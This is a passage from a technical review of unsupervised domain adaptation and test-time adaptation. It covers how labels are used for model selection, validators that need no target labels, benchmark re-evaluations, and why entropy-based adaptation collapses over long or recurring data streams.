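| Small updates in use | Most predictions start out right, and few inputs lie near the true boundary | Partly, if the inputs form no separate groups | Measures whether accuracy rose or fell |
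| Self-training | Wrong pseudo-labels are a minority and lie near correct ones | Partly, if some groups are isolated | Measures the share of wrong pseudo-labels |
| Fixed weights | The model is accurate enough as it is | No | Measures the error |

Knowing how the data arise can fill some of these gaps. Garg and colleagues associate label shift with problems in which the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms, and covariate shift with problems in which the input causes the label. A hospital that knows an epidemic has begun has good reason to correct the label proportions if its scanners are unchanged, but not if it has just replaced them.

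### How many target labels a check needs

One labeled target photograph would show which of the two rules for the fruit is right. Real applications have more possible explanations, but a few labels can still be enough to choose between those that make very different predictions.

In the earlier hospital example, 84% of the flagged target patients have pneumonia under label shift. Under covariate shift, flagged patients are as likely to have pneumonia as they were at the source hospital, so only 47% do. If doctors determine the true diagnosis of 20 randomly chosen flagged patients, they should find about 17 with pneumonia under label shift and about 9 under covariate shift. If they conclude that it is label shift when at least 14 have pneumonia, they will be wrong about 3% of the time in either case. Finding only 4 would suggest that neither explanation is right, and would fit the new scanner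 that makes healthy lungs look cloudier.

Measuring the error of a model takes more labels. If a model gets a share e of n randomly chosen target inputs wrong, an approximate 95% confidence interval for its error is

e ± 1.96 √(e(1 − e)/n)

With 20 errors in 100 labeled inputs, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate is about 12% to 28%. Estimating an error rate near 20% to within 5 percentage points takes 246 labels, and estimating it to within 2 points takes 1,537.

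Whether adaptation helped is a question about two models, and it is cheaper to answer if both classify the same inputs. Suppose adaptation corrects 8% of the predictions and spoils 4%, a gain of 4 points. The standard error of the measured gain is

√((0.08 + 0.04 − 0.04²)/n)

To have an 80% chance that the 95% interval excludes zero, the gain must be about 2.8 standard errors, which requires about 580 inputs. Testing the two models on separate samples would take about 1,440 inputs per model. With two classes, only the inputs on which the models disagree need labels, because when they agree, both are right or both are wrong. The models disagree on 12% of the 580 inputs, so the test needs about 70 labels.

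The sample has to be random, since the inputs that are easy to label are often easy to classify too. Rare classes need extra labels. If 10% of patients have pneumonia, 580 random patients include about 58 with the disease, which is enough to measure a sensitivity near 80% only to within about 10 points. The results also apply only to the conditions and model version sampled, so a model that keeps updating in fog has to be checked again when it starts to snow.

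## Do the gains survive when no target labels are available for tuning?

A few hundred labeled target inputs are enough to show whether adaptation has helped. Researchers who publish a new method always have them, because benchmarks come with labels, and most also use them for tuning. Every method has hyperparameters, settings that training doesn't learn, such as the learning rate, the number of passes over the data or the weight w on feature matching. With target labels, a researcher can train a model with each of many settings, measure every model's target accuracy and publish the best result, a practice called oracle selection. A hospital that adapts its model because it has no labels can't tune this way, so it may not reach the published accuracy.

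Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, examined model selection in 49 papers from leading conferences between 2015 and 2021. Thirty-five of the papers had official code, and in 30 cases that code used all the target labels to select models. Only 11 of the 35 papers described their selection method. Six claimed to use one of three well-known procedures that need no target labels, but the code for five of those six used the labels.

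### Equal tuning with target labels

Musgrave and colleagues then reimplemented methods from 20 papers and tuned them all equally. For each method and each pair of domains, they trained 100 models with randomly drawn settings, used the target labels to pick the best one, and trained four more models with its settings. They measured accuracy on target images held out from adaptation, whereas most papers report it on the images they adapt to. The table gives some of the averages. The digits task adapts a model from plain handwritten digits to digits on colored backgrounds. MCC (minimum class confusion) trains the network to confuse fewer classes with each other on target images.

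| Method | Office-31 (6 tasks) | Office-Home (12 tasks) | Digits (1 task) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 81.3% | 62.6% | 57.7% |
| MCD | 84.3% | 61.9% | 94.3% |
| DANN | 86.7% | 65.7% | 93.8% |
| CDAN | 85.3% | 66.0% | 88.1% |
| Entropy minimization | 85.8% | 66.7% | 56.4% |
| MCC | 87.9% | 69.8% | 63.1% |

DANN, the oldest of the feature-matching methods here, came within about 4 points of the best method on Office-Home and 2 points on Office-31. Papers from 2021 reported much larger gains over DANN. On the Office-Home task with the largest gap, their best methods beat DANN by an average of 20.3 points, while Musgrave and colleagues measured 7.9. The papers reported a gain of 32.5 points over a network without adaptation, compared with the 12.7 that Musgrave and colleagues measured. Part of the difference is probably because papers often copy the accuracy of older methods from earlier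 papers instead of tuning those methods again.

The ranking of methods also varied by dataset. MCC was the best single method on both sets of office and household objects, but on digits it was 30 points behind DANN. Musgrave and colleagues used the same optimizer, batch size and learning-rate schedule for every method, so some methods may be able to do better than they did here.

### Scores that need no target labels

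Without target labels, a developer needs another score for ranking models, called a validator. The simplest is accuracy on held-out source data. You et al. tested it on MCD with the VisDA images, and it picked a model with 66.4% target accuracy, while the best model had 72.6%. It worked well only when the two domains were nearly the same, such as photographs of the same objects from two cameras. Musgrave et al. found that models with low source accuracy also had low target accuracy, but many models with high source accuracy did badly on the target too. Source accuracy can therefore rule out poor models but can't pick the best one.

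Target entropy has the same weakness as a validator that it has as a training signal, since a network that confidently labels every image "bus" gets the best possible score. Musgrave and colleagues therefore used a score that rewards both confident and diverse predictions. It uses the same two terms that SHOT minimizes, with the sign reversed, so it shares SHOT's bias toward equal class proportions.

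Soft neighborhood density (SND) checks whether the target features form tight groups. For each target image, it applies a softmax to the similarities with all other target images. The score is the average entropy of the resulting distributions, and a high value means that each image has many close neighbors. If 1,000 images form ten tight clusters of 100, one per class, each image has 99 close neighbors and the score is about log 99, or 4.6. If the network instead maps all 1,000 images to one cluster, the score rises to log 999, or 6.9, so choosing the network with the highest score would select the useless one.

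Deep embedded validation (DEV), the method of You and colleagues, estimates the target error by importance weighting, but computes the weights from the model's features instead of the raw inputs. A domain classifier looks at the features of each held-out source example and outputs the probability M that they came from the source. With n_s source and n_t target examples, the weight is

w = (n_s / n_t) × (1 − M) / M

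If n_s = n_t, an example with M = 0.2 counts four times and one with M = 0.8 counts a quarter. With ℓ as the model's loss on an example, the score is

mean(wℓ) + η (mean(w) − 1), where η = −Cov(wℓ, w) / Var(w)

The first term is ordinary importance weighting. The second reduces its noise, using the fact that the weights should average 1. If a sample contains too many heavily weighted examples and these also have large losses, the correction lowers the estimate. But the formula for η divides by the variance of the weights. If a network gives every image the same features, the domain classifier can't tell the domains apart, so all the weights are equal, the variance is zero and the score is undefined. If the weights are almost equal, the score can be very large.

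Reverse validation, or circular validation, trains two models, which doubles the training time. The first adapts from source to target and assigns pseudo-labels to the target images. The second uses those pseudo-labels as ground truth and adapts back from target to source, where its accuracy can be measured.

Both DEV and reverse validation can give a perfect score to a model that is wrong on every target example. In the earlier example, where the features match perfectly but the two classes are swapped, every importance weight is 1 because the features are equally common in both domains. Importance weighting therefore estimates that the target error equals the source error of 0%, although the true target error is 100%. Reverse validation also finds no error, because the second model swaps the classes back. Both validators rely on the same untestable assumption as the methods they check,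 that matching features have matching labels.

### How much accuracy the validators lose

Musgrave and colleagues collected 1.36 million measurements on 11 pairs of domains and used each validator to choose the method, its settings and when to stop training. They also repeated the selection after discarding models whose source accuracy was below 98% of the unadapted network's. The figures below are averages over the 11 pairs.

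| Validator | Chosen from all models | Chosen after discarding | Best model by target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence and diversity | 68.2% | 68.7% | 82.6% |
| DEV | 3.1% | 67.5% | 82.4% |
| SND | 3.2% | 3.2% | 82.2% |
| SND with the sign reversed | 44.2% | 63.8% | 82.2% |

SND chose models with 3.2% accuracy on Office-31, which has 31 classes, and 1.5% on Office-Home, which has 65. A network that gives every image the same label gets the same scores, 1/31 and 1/65. DEV also chose such models until the source accuracy filter removed them. Even the best label-free choice lost about 14 points, more than three times the gap between DANN and MCC on Office-Home.

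Skipping adaptation would have been better. On the same 11 pairs, the unadapted network averaged about 71.5%, higher than any validator achieved. That average was measured on held-out target images and the table's figures on the images used for adaptation, but in Musgrave and colleagues' tests this difference changed average accuracy by at most 1.5 points.

The losses are smaller when a developer has already chosen a method and only needs to tune its settings. Tuning with DEV lost 3.3 points on average for MCC, and tuning with the confidence and diversity score lost only 1.2 for BSP, a method that limits the dominant directions in the features. But a validator that works well with a method is of little use if the method doesn't help, and BSP averaged 62.1% on Office-Home even with oracle selection, slightly below no adaptation. Losses for many combinations of method and validator also varied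 widely across tasks. For ATDOC, a pseudo-labeling method, the average loss was 10.5 points with a standard deviation of 17.1.

The Transfer Score is a later attempt to do better. Yang, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *Can We Evaluate Domain Adaptation Models Without Target-Domain Labels?*, first tried using the distance between the domains' features. Lower distances went with higher target accuracy, with a correlation of 0.75 for maximum mean discrepancy and 0.65 for the proxy distance, but neither was precise enough to select a model. Their own score is

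−U + H + |I| / log K

Here K is the number of classes, and I is the confidence and diversity score. H, the Hopkins statistic, measures how strongly the target features cluster. U measures how unevenly the classifier divides the feature space. It is the mean squared difference between the angles separating the class weights and the angle that would separate them all if they were evenly spread.

On four Office-Home tasks, the method with the highest Transfer Score was also the most accurate. Using the score to decide when to stop training gave FixMatch 66.6% accuracy on VisDA, compared with 49.2% after the last pass over the data. For MDD on one DomainNet task, it lowered accuracy slightly, from 42.9% to 42.5%. Yang and colleagues ran these comparisons themselves, and they concede that the score may miss the best method when the candidates are close. Two of its three parts also favor classifiers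 that treat the classes evenly, which could make it unreliable if the target proportions are very uneven, although it worked on DomainNet, whose classes are unbalanced.

### Same entropy, different accuracy

Even runs with identical settings can differ in accuracy without a validator detecting it. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran DeYO, which minimizes entropy on selected inputs, five times on ImageNet photographs with heavy zoom blur. The model received one image at a time, and only the random seed changed between runs. One run ended with an entropy of 0.247 and an accuracy of 45.1%, and another with an entropy of 0.241 and an accuracy of 34.6%.

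The run with the lowest entropy, 0.241, scored 34.6%, so choosing by entropy would have done worse than choosing at random, which averages 38.4%. The size of the update didn't identify the better run either, because all five moved the parameters a similar distance from their starting values (0.88 to 0.95), though they ended about 0.5 apart from one another. The test is small and covers only one corruption, and Shamsi and colleagues use it to support their own method, which averages several differently adapted copies of a model. It still shows that a 10-point difference between two published methods may be partly luck if each was run only once in this setting.

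### Broader re-evaluations

Musgrave and colleagues tested only image classification and didn't test reverse validation. *SKADA-Bench* (Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2024) covered 51 shifts in images, text, tables and brain signals. It focused on 20 "shallow" methods, which adapt a simple classifier on fixed features, and compared validators by how well their scores correlated with target accuracy.

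| Validator | Correlation with target accuracy |
|---|---|
| Target labels (not available in practice) | 0.98 |
| Reverse validation | 0.71 |
| Importance weighting | 0.56 |
| MixVal | 0.34 |
| DEV, target entropy, SND | at most 0.06 |

MixVal blends pairs of target inputs and checks whether the model's answers to the blends agree with its pseudo-labels. Reverse validation did best, but models with a nearly perfect score had accuracies from 50% to 100%. Some methods lost up to 10% accuracy when tuned with a validator instead of target labels.

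Simple linear transformations of the data, such as covariance matching and a linear form of optimal transport, had the best average rank. The linear transport method raised accuracy from 59% to 82% on newsgroup posts, but only from 56% to 57% on Office-Home, and on Amazon reviews none of the 20 methods beat the unadapted classifier's 70%. These results are somewhat optimistic because Lalou and colleagues reported each method with the validator that gave it the highest average target accuracy, a choice that requires target labels.

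Results on real-world shifts are no more encouraging. In 2022, Sagawa, Koh and co-authors added unlabeled data to eight of the WILDS datasets and found that feature matching, self-training and pretraining on the unlabeled data had only limited success compared with ordinary training on labeled data.

The UDA-Bench study by Kalluri and colleagues doesn't settle the question, because it kept original settings that were often chosen using target labels (oracle selection). It kept them to limit computation. Its experiment on the amount of unlabeled data alone took about 14,000 GPU hours with one setting per method, and searching 100 settings, as Musgrave and colleagues did, would have taken about 1.4 million.

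### Tuning on a stream

Test-time adaptation is harder to tune because the model has to make predictions while it learns and can't go back to try another setting. Many methods also have several hyperparameters. In *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2023) counted between one and six in each of 11 published methods. They ran Tent on small images with Gaussian noise and varied only the learning rate and the number of gradient steps per batch. The table shows the resulting accuracy.

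| Learning rate | 1 step | 3 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 67.2% | 71.3% | 72.5% |
| 0.001 | 69.6% | 73.4% | 73.7% |
| 0.005 | 73.3% | 70.8% | 33.7% |
| 0.01 | 66.7% | 38.5% | 30.5% |
| 0.05 | 26.7% | 16.9% | 19.4% |

The learning rate and the number of steps have to be tuned together. With one step, the best learning rate is 0.005, but increasing the steps to five at that rate lowers the result by 40 points. At a learning rate of 0.001, the extra steps help. Across the full grid, the worst setting was 59.2 points below the best for Tent and 64.4 points below for SHOT.

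Tuning isn't easy even with target labels. Zhao and colleagues ran SHOT for many steps on each batch and used the true labels to keep the most accurate version of the model. Accuracy improved over the first several batches and then dropped quickly. Later updates start from the version that is best for the current batch, which may be too specialized for later batches. Tuning therefore has to account for the whole stream. The next section covers long streams.

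The choice of network also matters. Zhao and colleagues found that some ways of altering training images make a network more robust when it is not adapted, but make adaptation less effective. Even with the best settings and suitable networks, all the methods did poorly when class proportions changed or when a misleading cue, such as the background of a bird photograph, became less reliable.

In 2024, Cygert and co-authors compared test-time adaptation methods using rules that choose hyperparameters without test labels. Under these rules, some recent methods did worse than older ones, and the only method that was robust to the choice of rule resets the model to its original state after every step. They also found that the only rules that worked consistently used some supervision, either a few labeled test inputs or the original training data.

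Published comparisons also tend to ignore how long adaptation takes. Alfarra and co-authors proposed a test in which new inputs keep arriving while a method adapts, so a slow method adapts to fewer of them. If a camera records ten images a second, MEMO, which takes one second per image, could adapt to only one frame in ten. They found that simple, fast methods can beat newer, slower ones under such limits. For example, SHOT, from 2020, beat a method from 2023.

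### The defense of the published gains

Oracle selection is a legitimate way to measure what a method can achieve. Without it, a researcher couldn't tell a bad method from a bad validator. Musgrave and colleagues used it for this reason and found gains, including 36 points for DANN on digits.

You et al. also had much better results with DEV than Musgrave et al. did. On VisDA, DEV chose an MCD model with 72.42% accuracy, compared with 72.55% for the best model according to target labels. On Office-31 with CDAN, the averages were 87.75% for DEV's choices and 88.16% for the best models. The two studies are compatible because You et al. chose among a few sensible settings for one method at a time, whereas Musgrave et al. drew settings at random for many methods, and some of the models collapsed. DEV may work well enough for a developer who starts from reasonable settings and checks source accuracy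 first.

The strongest evidence that the gains survive comes from MCC. It gained about 7 points over no adaptation on Office-Home with oracle selection, and it typically lost about 3 points when DEV chose its settings, which still leaves a gain. In Lalou and colleagues' tests, MCC with MixVal raised accuracy from 58% to 66% on Office-Home and from 77% to 83% on Office-31, but lowered it by a point on brain signals. However, only target labels could show that MCC works well with these validators. A developer who relies on this result is assuming that a combination that works on images of household objects will also work on, say, X-rays.

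Many researchers respond that they use the same settings on every task instead of tuning for each one. You et al. point out that those settings were most likely chosen on a task with target labels. This is acceptable if the reported results don't include that task. The VisDA challenge worked this way, with a labeled validation set that differed from both the source and the target data. Rusak et al. similarly tuned on separate corruptions.

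### A test that could settle the dispute

The two sides could agree on an experiment that treats the method, its range of settings and its validator as one package.

1. Researchers develop the package on one group of shifts, with all the labels they like, and then fix every choice, including when to stop.
2. They run it on shifts of other kinds that nobody used during development. The validator may also choose the unadapted network.
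3. They measure accuracy on separate target images, or in order of arrival for a stream, with several random seeds and a time limit.
4. They report four results: no adaptation, the validator's choice, the best choice by target labels, and a model that used a small number of target labels.

If the adapted network chosen by the validator beats the unadapted network on most of the new shifts, by more than the variation between seeds, users can get the gains in practice. If only the network chosen with target labels does so, the method works, but nobody can yet use it reliably without those labels.

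The fourth result matters because labeling some target data may be the cheaper solution. Musgrave and colleagues and You and colleagues both argue that a developer who has some target labels should train on them instead of using them to choose a model. It isn't obvious that this holds when there are only a few labels. A hundred labels are too few to tell whether MCC or DANN is more accurate, but enough to reject a collapsed model or a learning rate that cuts accuracy from 73% to 30%. Failures of that size account for much of the accuracy lost by choosing models with validators, and even 20 labels would reveal most of them.

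## Does adaptation stay stable over long and changing streams?

Settings that work for the first thousand batches can ruin a model by the ten-thousandth, because in online adaptation each update starts from the weights left by earlier updates and learns from predictions those weights produced. Suppose fog makes a network label some trucks as buses. Training on these predictions makes the network a little more likely to label similar images as buses, so it mislabels a few more trucks in the next batch, and the next update reinforces the error. Researchers call this error accumulation. The model has collapsed once it is less accurate than its unadapted version.

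In the worst case, the model gives nearly every input the same label, and Kang and Guo proved a bound that explains how entropy minimization leads there. If every input in a batch has the same top class, the average probability of that class over the batch is at least

exp(−L)

where L is the mean entropy of the predictions. As noted for the entropy gradient, log pₖ for the top class is never below −H. The top probability is therefore at least exp(−H) for each input, and averaging over the batch gives the bound. At a mean entropy of 0.5 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), the shared class has at least 61% of the probability. At 0.05 nats it has at least 95%. Since an entropy step always raises the score of the leading class, further training pushes the share toward 100%.

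The bound doesn't apply to a batch whose inputs have different top classes. Half the images could be confident buses and half confident trucks, with an entropy near zero and every answer correct. Kang and Guo argue that corruption can bring about the dangerous case in vision-language models, because it moves the features of different images closer together. Suppose that all the image features in a batch lie within a distance ε of one direction, and that along this direction the best-matching class leads every other class by at least ρ. With K classes and a softmax temperature τ, the average probability of that class is at least

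1 − (K − 1) exp(−(ρ − 2ε)/τ)

For 10 classes, τ = 0.01, ρ = 0.1 and ε = 0.02, the bound is about 98%. For ε = 0.04 it is negative and therefore uninformative, so the argument applies only to strongly compressed features.

### Skewed predictions before adaptation begins

Most batches start from a milder imbalance. In *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026) compared the share of inputs assigned to one class before and after entropy minimization. They used two networks with group normalization, one trained to detect tumors in tissue slides from a single hospital and the other trained on ImageNet.

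| Shift | Class | True share | Predicted before | Predicted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slides from hospital 4 | Normal tissue | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Slides from hospital 5 | Normal tissue | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| ImageNet with moderate noise | Christmas stocking | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| ImageNet in the thickest fog | Geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |

A mild skew shrank at hospital 4, while a strong one at hospital 5 grew until the network classified every slide as normal. According to Nielen and colleagues, the new hospital's slides move part of the tumor cluster across the boundary into the normal region. Entropy minimization usually leaves the final classifier unchanged, so it can't move the boundary, and it pulls the merged cluster together on the wrong side. They suspect that many foggy images look like geysers.

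They call the initial skew the root cause of collapse. Four cases are too few to establish that, but the fog result fits what Niu and colleagues found under the same thick fog. Tent reduced the error of the ResNet-50 with batch normalization to 42.5%, probably because recomputing the statistics removed much of the skew before the gradient steps began. Group normalization doesn't allow that recomputation.

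Nielen and colleagues' remedy multiplies the entropy of each input by 1/(K × q), where q is the share of inputs with the same predicted label. At hospital 5, a slide predicted normal would count 0.59 times and one predicted tumor 3.3 times, so the two groups would have equal influence. The method prevented collapse in their tests. However, a screening clinic might really have 85% normal slides, and without labels, its predictions would look the same as those at hospital 5.

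A similar collapse can happen within a single image. In segmentation, a model labels every pixel, and the background often covers most of the picture. *Balanced Prompt Adaptation against Entropy-Induced Collapse for Test-Time Binary Segmentation* (Wang, Webster-Ford and colleagues, 2026) proves that collapse can occur in a simplified model where every background pixel starts with a score of −a, every foreground pixel starts with a score of a, and adaptation can only add the same shift b to every score. If most pixels are background and a is at most about 0.77 (a confidence of 68%), gradient descent on the entropy lowers b without limit, at any learning rate. Once b is below −a, the model labels every pixel as background. This is the same drift as in the earlier two-class example with one adjustable shift.

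Real updates don't move all pixels equally, but measurements on skin lesion images support the same conclusion. Adapting normalization layers with entropy lowered the Dice score, an overlap measure between 0 and 1, from 0.486 to 0.427, and entropy-based prompt tuning lowered it to 0.006. The same normalization updates helped on everyday photographs, whose regions are less uneven. The researchers reset the model before every image, so a few steps on one image were enough to cause the drops.

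### Short benchmarks hid the collapse

Until 2023, the usual test of continual adaptation on ImageNet joined the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C at their highest severity into one stream of 750,000 images. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) introduced Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC), a benchmark with streams of 7.5 million images. Every image has two corruptions, and one grows in small steps while the other fades. CCC has three difficulty levels, at which an unadapted ResNet-50 classifies about 34%, 17% and 2% of the images correctly. Press and colleagues kept the difficulty nearly constant within each stream by measuring the ResNet-50's accuracy on more than 463 million corrupted images beforehand. A fall in accuracy during a stream therefore comes from the adaptation rather than from harder images.

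The next table compares a ResNet-50's accuracy on the old short stream and on the long medium-difficulty streams, which are about as hard as the short one.

| Method | Short stream | Long stream |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Recomputed statistics | 31.5% | 27.9% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 1.4% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 7.7% |
| EATA without weight anchoring | 43.8% | 1.1% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 35.4% |
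| Reset every 1,000 steps (RDumb) | 46.5% | 38.9% |

CoTTA, a method designed for continual adaptation, nearly doubled the unadapted model's accuracy on the short stream but fell to less than half of it on the long one. EATA without its anchoring looked stable for 750,000 images and then collapsed almost completely. Recomputing statistics for each batch carries nothing over from the previous one, so errors can't accumulate, and this approach beat several more elaborate methods on the long stream.

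RDumb is a deliberately simple method that minimizes entropy on selected inputs, as EATA does, and resets to the original weights every 1,000 steps, or 64,000 images. Averaged over five benchmarks, accuracy was 20.5% without adaptation, 9.2% with Tent and 37.9% with RDumb. Two of those benchmarks are short. On the three levels of the long benchmark alone, the averages were 17.6% without adaptation, 1.9% with Tent and 32.6% with RDumb.

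The exact reset interval mattered little between 1,000 and 2,000 steps. On corruptions set aside for tuning, accuracy was 46.7% with a reset every 1,000 steps and 46.4% with one every 2,000, but only 42.1% with one every 125. Accuracy on a new corruption peaked after about 12,500 images, or 200 steps, and then fell more slowly than it had risen. A reset therefore causes a short stretch of poor predictions but removes the errors built up since the last one.

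Resetting did not always work. On the hardest streams, a Swin transformer scored 9.3% without adaptation and 8.0% with RDumb, which counts as collapse by the benchmark's definition. With another transformer, ViT-B/16, EATA scored 38.5% on the medium streams, below both the unadapted network (42.0%) and RDumb (50.2%).

### Why the same objective first helps and then harms

Minimizing entropy can improve accuracy even when a network adapts only to images it initially misclassifies. In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) tested whether the method works by reinforcing answers that are already right, using ImageNet photographs with moderate noise. They removed every image that a ResNet-50 classified correctly at the start (45% of the total), adapted the network with Tent on the rest, and measured its accuracy on separate images. Accuracy still rose by 10.5 percentage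 points, compared with 12.4 when they removed nothing. It rose by 7.9 points even when they removed every image whose true class was among the network's top ten guesses.

The correct answers are therefore not the main source of the gain. Press and colleagues instead tracked the features of a ResNet-50 over 50,000 steps of adaptation on three benchmarks of corrupted images. They measured how tightly the features formed separate clusters and how far the centers of those clusters were from each class's average features on clean images.

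The clusters became tighter in more than 98% of cases, both while accuracy rose and while it fell. The distances hardly changed while accuracy was rising but grew a great deal afterward. In the falling phase, the correlation between the change in distance and the change in accuracy was −0.79. A tight cluster of foggy buses is easy to classify as long as it lies near the clean buses, because the final classifier still labels that region as buses. Further steps keep tightening the clusters and pushing them apart, until they no longer lie in the regions that the classifier assigns to their classes. These correlations describe the sequence well but don't prove that the drift causes the errors.

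The length of the helpful phase varied between datasets, so a developer can't rely on stopping after a fixed number of steps. Measuring the drift requires labeled clean images, which a deployed system may not have. In the RDumb experiments, the size of the network's weights, another possible warning sign, grew sharply only after accuracy had collapsed.

*The Entropy Enigma* estimates accuracy without target labels by counting how many of 1,000 images change their predicted label during 1,000 steps of adaptation with resets. Images on which the network was initially confident get more weight. A fitted curve maps a weighted count of 0 to an accuracy of 75.7% and a count of 100 to about 47%. The average error over 23 datasets was 5.75 points. The method estimates the original network's accuracy on the new data, so it can indicate a difficult shift but not that the adapted model has already collapsed.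 Fitting the curve also requires labeled images with known corruptions.

### When the same conditions come back

A surveillance camera sees the same cycle of light every day. To test adaptation under recurring conditions like these, Hoang, Vo and Do (2023), in *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, ran methods repeatedly through the same sequence of corruptions. Because the conditions are identical on each pass, any rise in error from one pass to the next comes from the method. RoTTA, a method designed for streams in which conditions change and inputs of the same class arrive together, worked well on the first few passes through CIFAR-10-C, but within 20 passes its error had risen above that of the unadapted model.

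To find out why, they analyzed a one-dimensional classifier that stores a center for each of two classes and assigns every input to the better-fitting class. After each batch, it moves a class's center a fraction α of the way toward the average of the inputs that it has just assigned to that class. Let Δ be the distance between the two true centers, and d the distance from the stored center of class 0 to the true center of class 1. If p₀ is the true share of class 0, and ε is the share of inputs labeled 0 that really belong to class 1, then

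dₜ − dₜ₋₁ ≤ α p₀ (Δ − dₜ₋₁ / (1 − εₜ))

The stored center is certain to move closer to the wrong class when εₜ is greater than 1 − dₜ₋₁/Δ, the fraction of the distance it has already covered. Suppose the true centers are 0 and 10 and the stored center of class 0 has drifted to 2. It drifts further only if more than 20% of the inputs labeled 0 are mislabeled, so at a constant 20% the drift would stop there. But an ordinary classifier places the boundary halfway between the centers, so the boundary has moved from 5 to 6, and more inputs from class 1 now get the label 0. If the share of wrong labels keeps rising this way, the center of class 0 ends up in the middle of all the data, and the classifier assigns everything to class 0. Hoang and colleagues consider this state irreversible without a reset.

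They treat the share of wrong labels as an input and set it by deliberately flipping correct labels. The theorem therefore describes the effect of wrong labels but not how often they occur in a real network. It does identify which factors a designer can influence (the size of the update and the quality of the labels) and which come with the data (the mix of classes and how far apart they are).

PeTTA measures how far the average features of each class have moved from their original positions. As the distance grows, it makes smaller updates and pulls the weights more strongly toward their original values. It needs a small sample of source images to determine the original feature positions.

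### What each remedy guards against

**Sample filtering** protects against bad training signals. EATA skips inputs whose prediction entropy exceeds 0.4 × log 1000, or 2.76 nats, and inputs whose predictions resemble the running average of earlier ones. The second rule keeps a long run of bus images from repeatedly pushing the model toward predicting "bus". But confidently wrong predictions pass the first rule, and EATA still collapses without its anchoring, which shows that filtering slows the buildup of errors but doesn't prevent it. Nielen and colleagues add that discarding inputs is wasteful in medicine, where data is often scarce.

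**Weight anchoring** protects against drift. EATA adds a penalty that grows as the weights move away from their original values, and it penalizes changes to some weights more than others. On the long streams of medium difficulty, accuracy was 35.4% with the penalty and 1.1% without it. The penalty also slows useful changes, which lowered accuracy by 2 points on the short stream. With ViT-B/16, it didn't prevent collapse, even when made stronger.

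**Flat minima** make the model less sensitive to any single bad step. SAR combines filtering with sharpness-aware minimization, which computes the gradient at a slightly worse point than the current weights:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ + r ∇L(θ)/‖∇L(θ)‖)

Here r is the size of the trial step uphill. The updates favor regions where the loss stays low even if the weights change a little, so a noisy gradient does less harm. The formula does not remove an error that all the gradients share, such as a steady push toward one class.

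As in self-training, CoTTA trains its student to match the steadier predictions of an **averaged teacher**. When the source model is unsure about an image, the teacher averages its predictions over altered copies of it. CoTTA also uses **random restoration**, which gives each of the student's weights a 0.1% chance of returning to its original value at every step. This limits how long any one weight can drift, since about 63% of the weights will have been reset at least once after 1,000 steps.

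**A class-balanced memory** protects against streams in which one class arrives at a time. A camera outside a bus depot might deliver 64 buses in a row, and a training step on that batch would raise the probability of "bus" for every image. NOTE (2022) and RoTTA (2023) keep a small memory of recent images, with a similar number from each class, and train on it instead of the latest batch. Hoang and colleagues' theorem supports this idea, because the mix of classes affects the speed of the drift. But the true labels aren't available, so the memory has to be balanced using predicted ones. If the network labels half the trucks as buses, those trucks take up places meant for buses, and the memory is unbalanced even though its predicted labels are evenly spread.

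### Averaged teachers only delay collapse

Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, challenged the belief that an averaged teacher prevents collapse. At each step, the teacher keeps a share β of its own weights, usually 0.999, and takes the rest from the student. After n steps its weights are

βⁿ θ₀ + (1 − β) Σᵢ βⁿ⁻ⁱ θᵢ

where θ₀ are the original weights and θᵢ are the student's weights after step i. The original weights make up 37% of the teacher after 1,000 steps and 0.7% after 5,000. By then, the teacher is almost entirely an average of past students, including their mistakes, and it produces the labels for the next student.

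Sójka and colleagues instead propose setting β to 1, which fixes the teacher at the original weights. The student still learns, because it has to match the teacher on differently altered versions of the same image. To isolate the effect, they adapted a ResNet-50 with only CoTTA's matching loss on a stream that repeats ImageNet-C 20 times. The unadapted network scored 18.0%. The student scored 7.9% with an averaged teacher and 31.3% with a fixed one. On a single pass the two were close, at 27.3% and 28.8%.

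In the same paper, recomputing the normalization statistics without any gradient steps gave 31.4% on this stream, about the same as the 31.3% with the fixed teacher. The fixed teacher therefore prevented harm but added nothing. It did help with a second loss, which brings the features of altered copies of an image together and pushes those of different images apart. With that loss, the student scored 36.9% with a fixed teacher and 22.1% with an averaged one.

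The complete methods behaved less uniformly. The next table shows their accuracy with batches of 64 on two streams repeated 20 times and on one CCC stream of medium difficulty.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C, 20 times | ImageNet-C, 20 times | CCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 56.5% | 18.0% | 16.8% |
| Recomputed statistics | 79.1% | 31.4% | 27.3% |
| Tent | 20.1% | 11.1% | 1.2% |
| EATA | 61.6% | 43.3% | 36.3% |
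| SAR | 79.2% | 39.9% | 22.3% |
| RDumb | 81.1% | 41.7% | 37.0% |
| PeTTA | 83.7% | 36.9% | 13.4% |
| CoTTA | 56.0% | 52.8% | 8.3% |
| CoTTA, fixed teacher | 68.3% | 35.4% | 26.3% |
| RoTTA | 82.3% | 13.2% | 1.1% |
| RoTTA, fixed teacher | 79.7% | 32.9% | 21.7% |

The full CoTTA was by far the best method on the repeated ImageNet-C, and keeping its teacher fixed lowered accuracy by 17 points. Some of the full method's accuracy may come from the repetition, since the same images return 20 times. Its accuracy rose from 36.8% on a single pass to 52.8% with repetition, but the method collapsed on CCC, which crops its images at random each time. PeTTA also held up on the repeated streams and collapsed on CCC, although it was designed for long use.

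RoTTA did well on the repeated CIFAR-10-C, which seems to contradict Hoang and colleagues, but their inputs arrived grouped by class, which is probably the main reason for the difference. As Sójka and colleagues sorted the images more strongly by class, every method got worse, but the versions with fixed teachers declined less.

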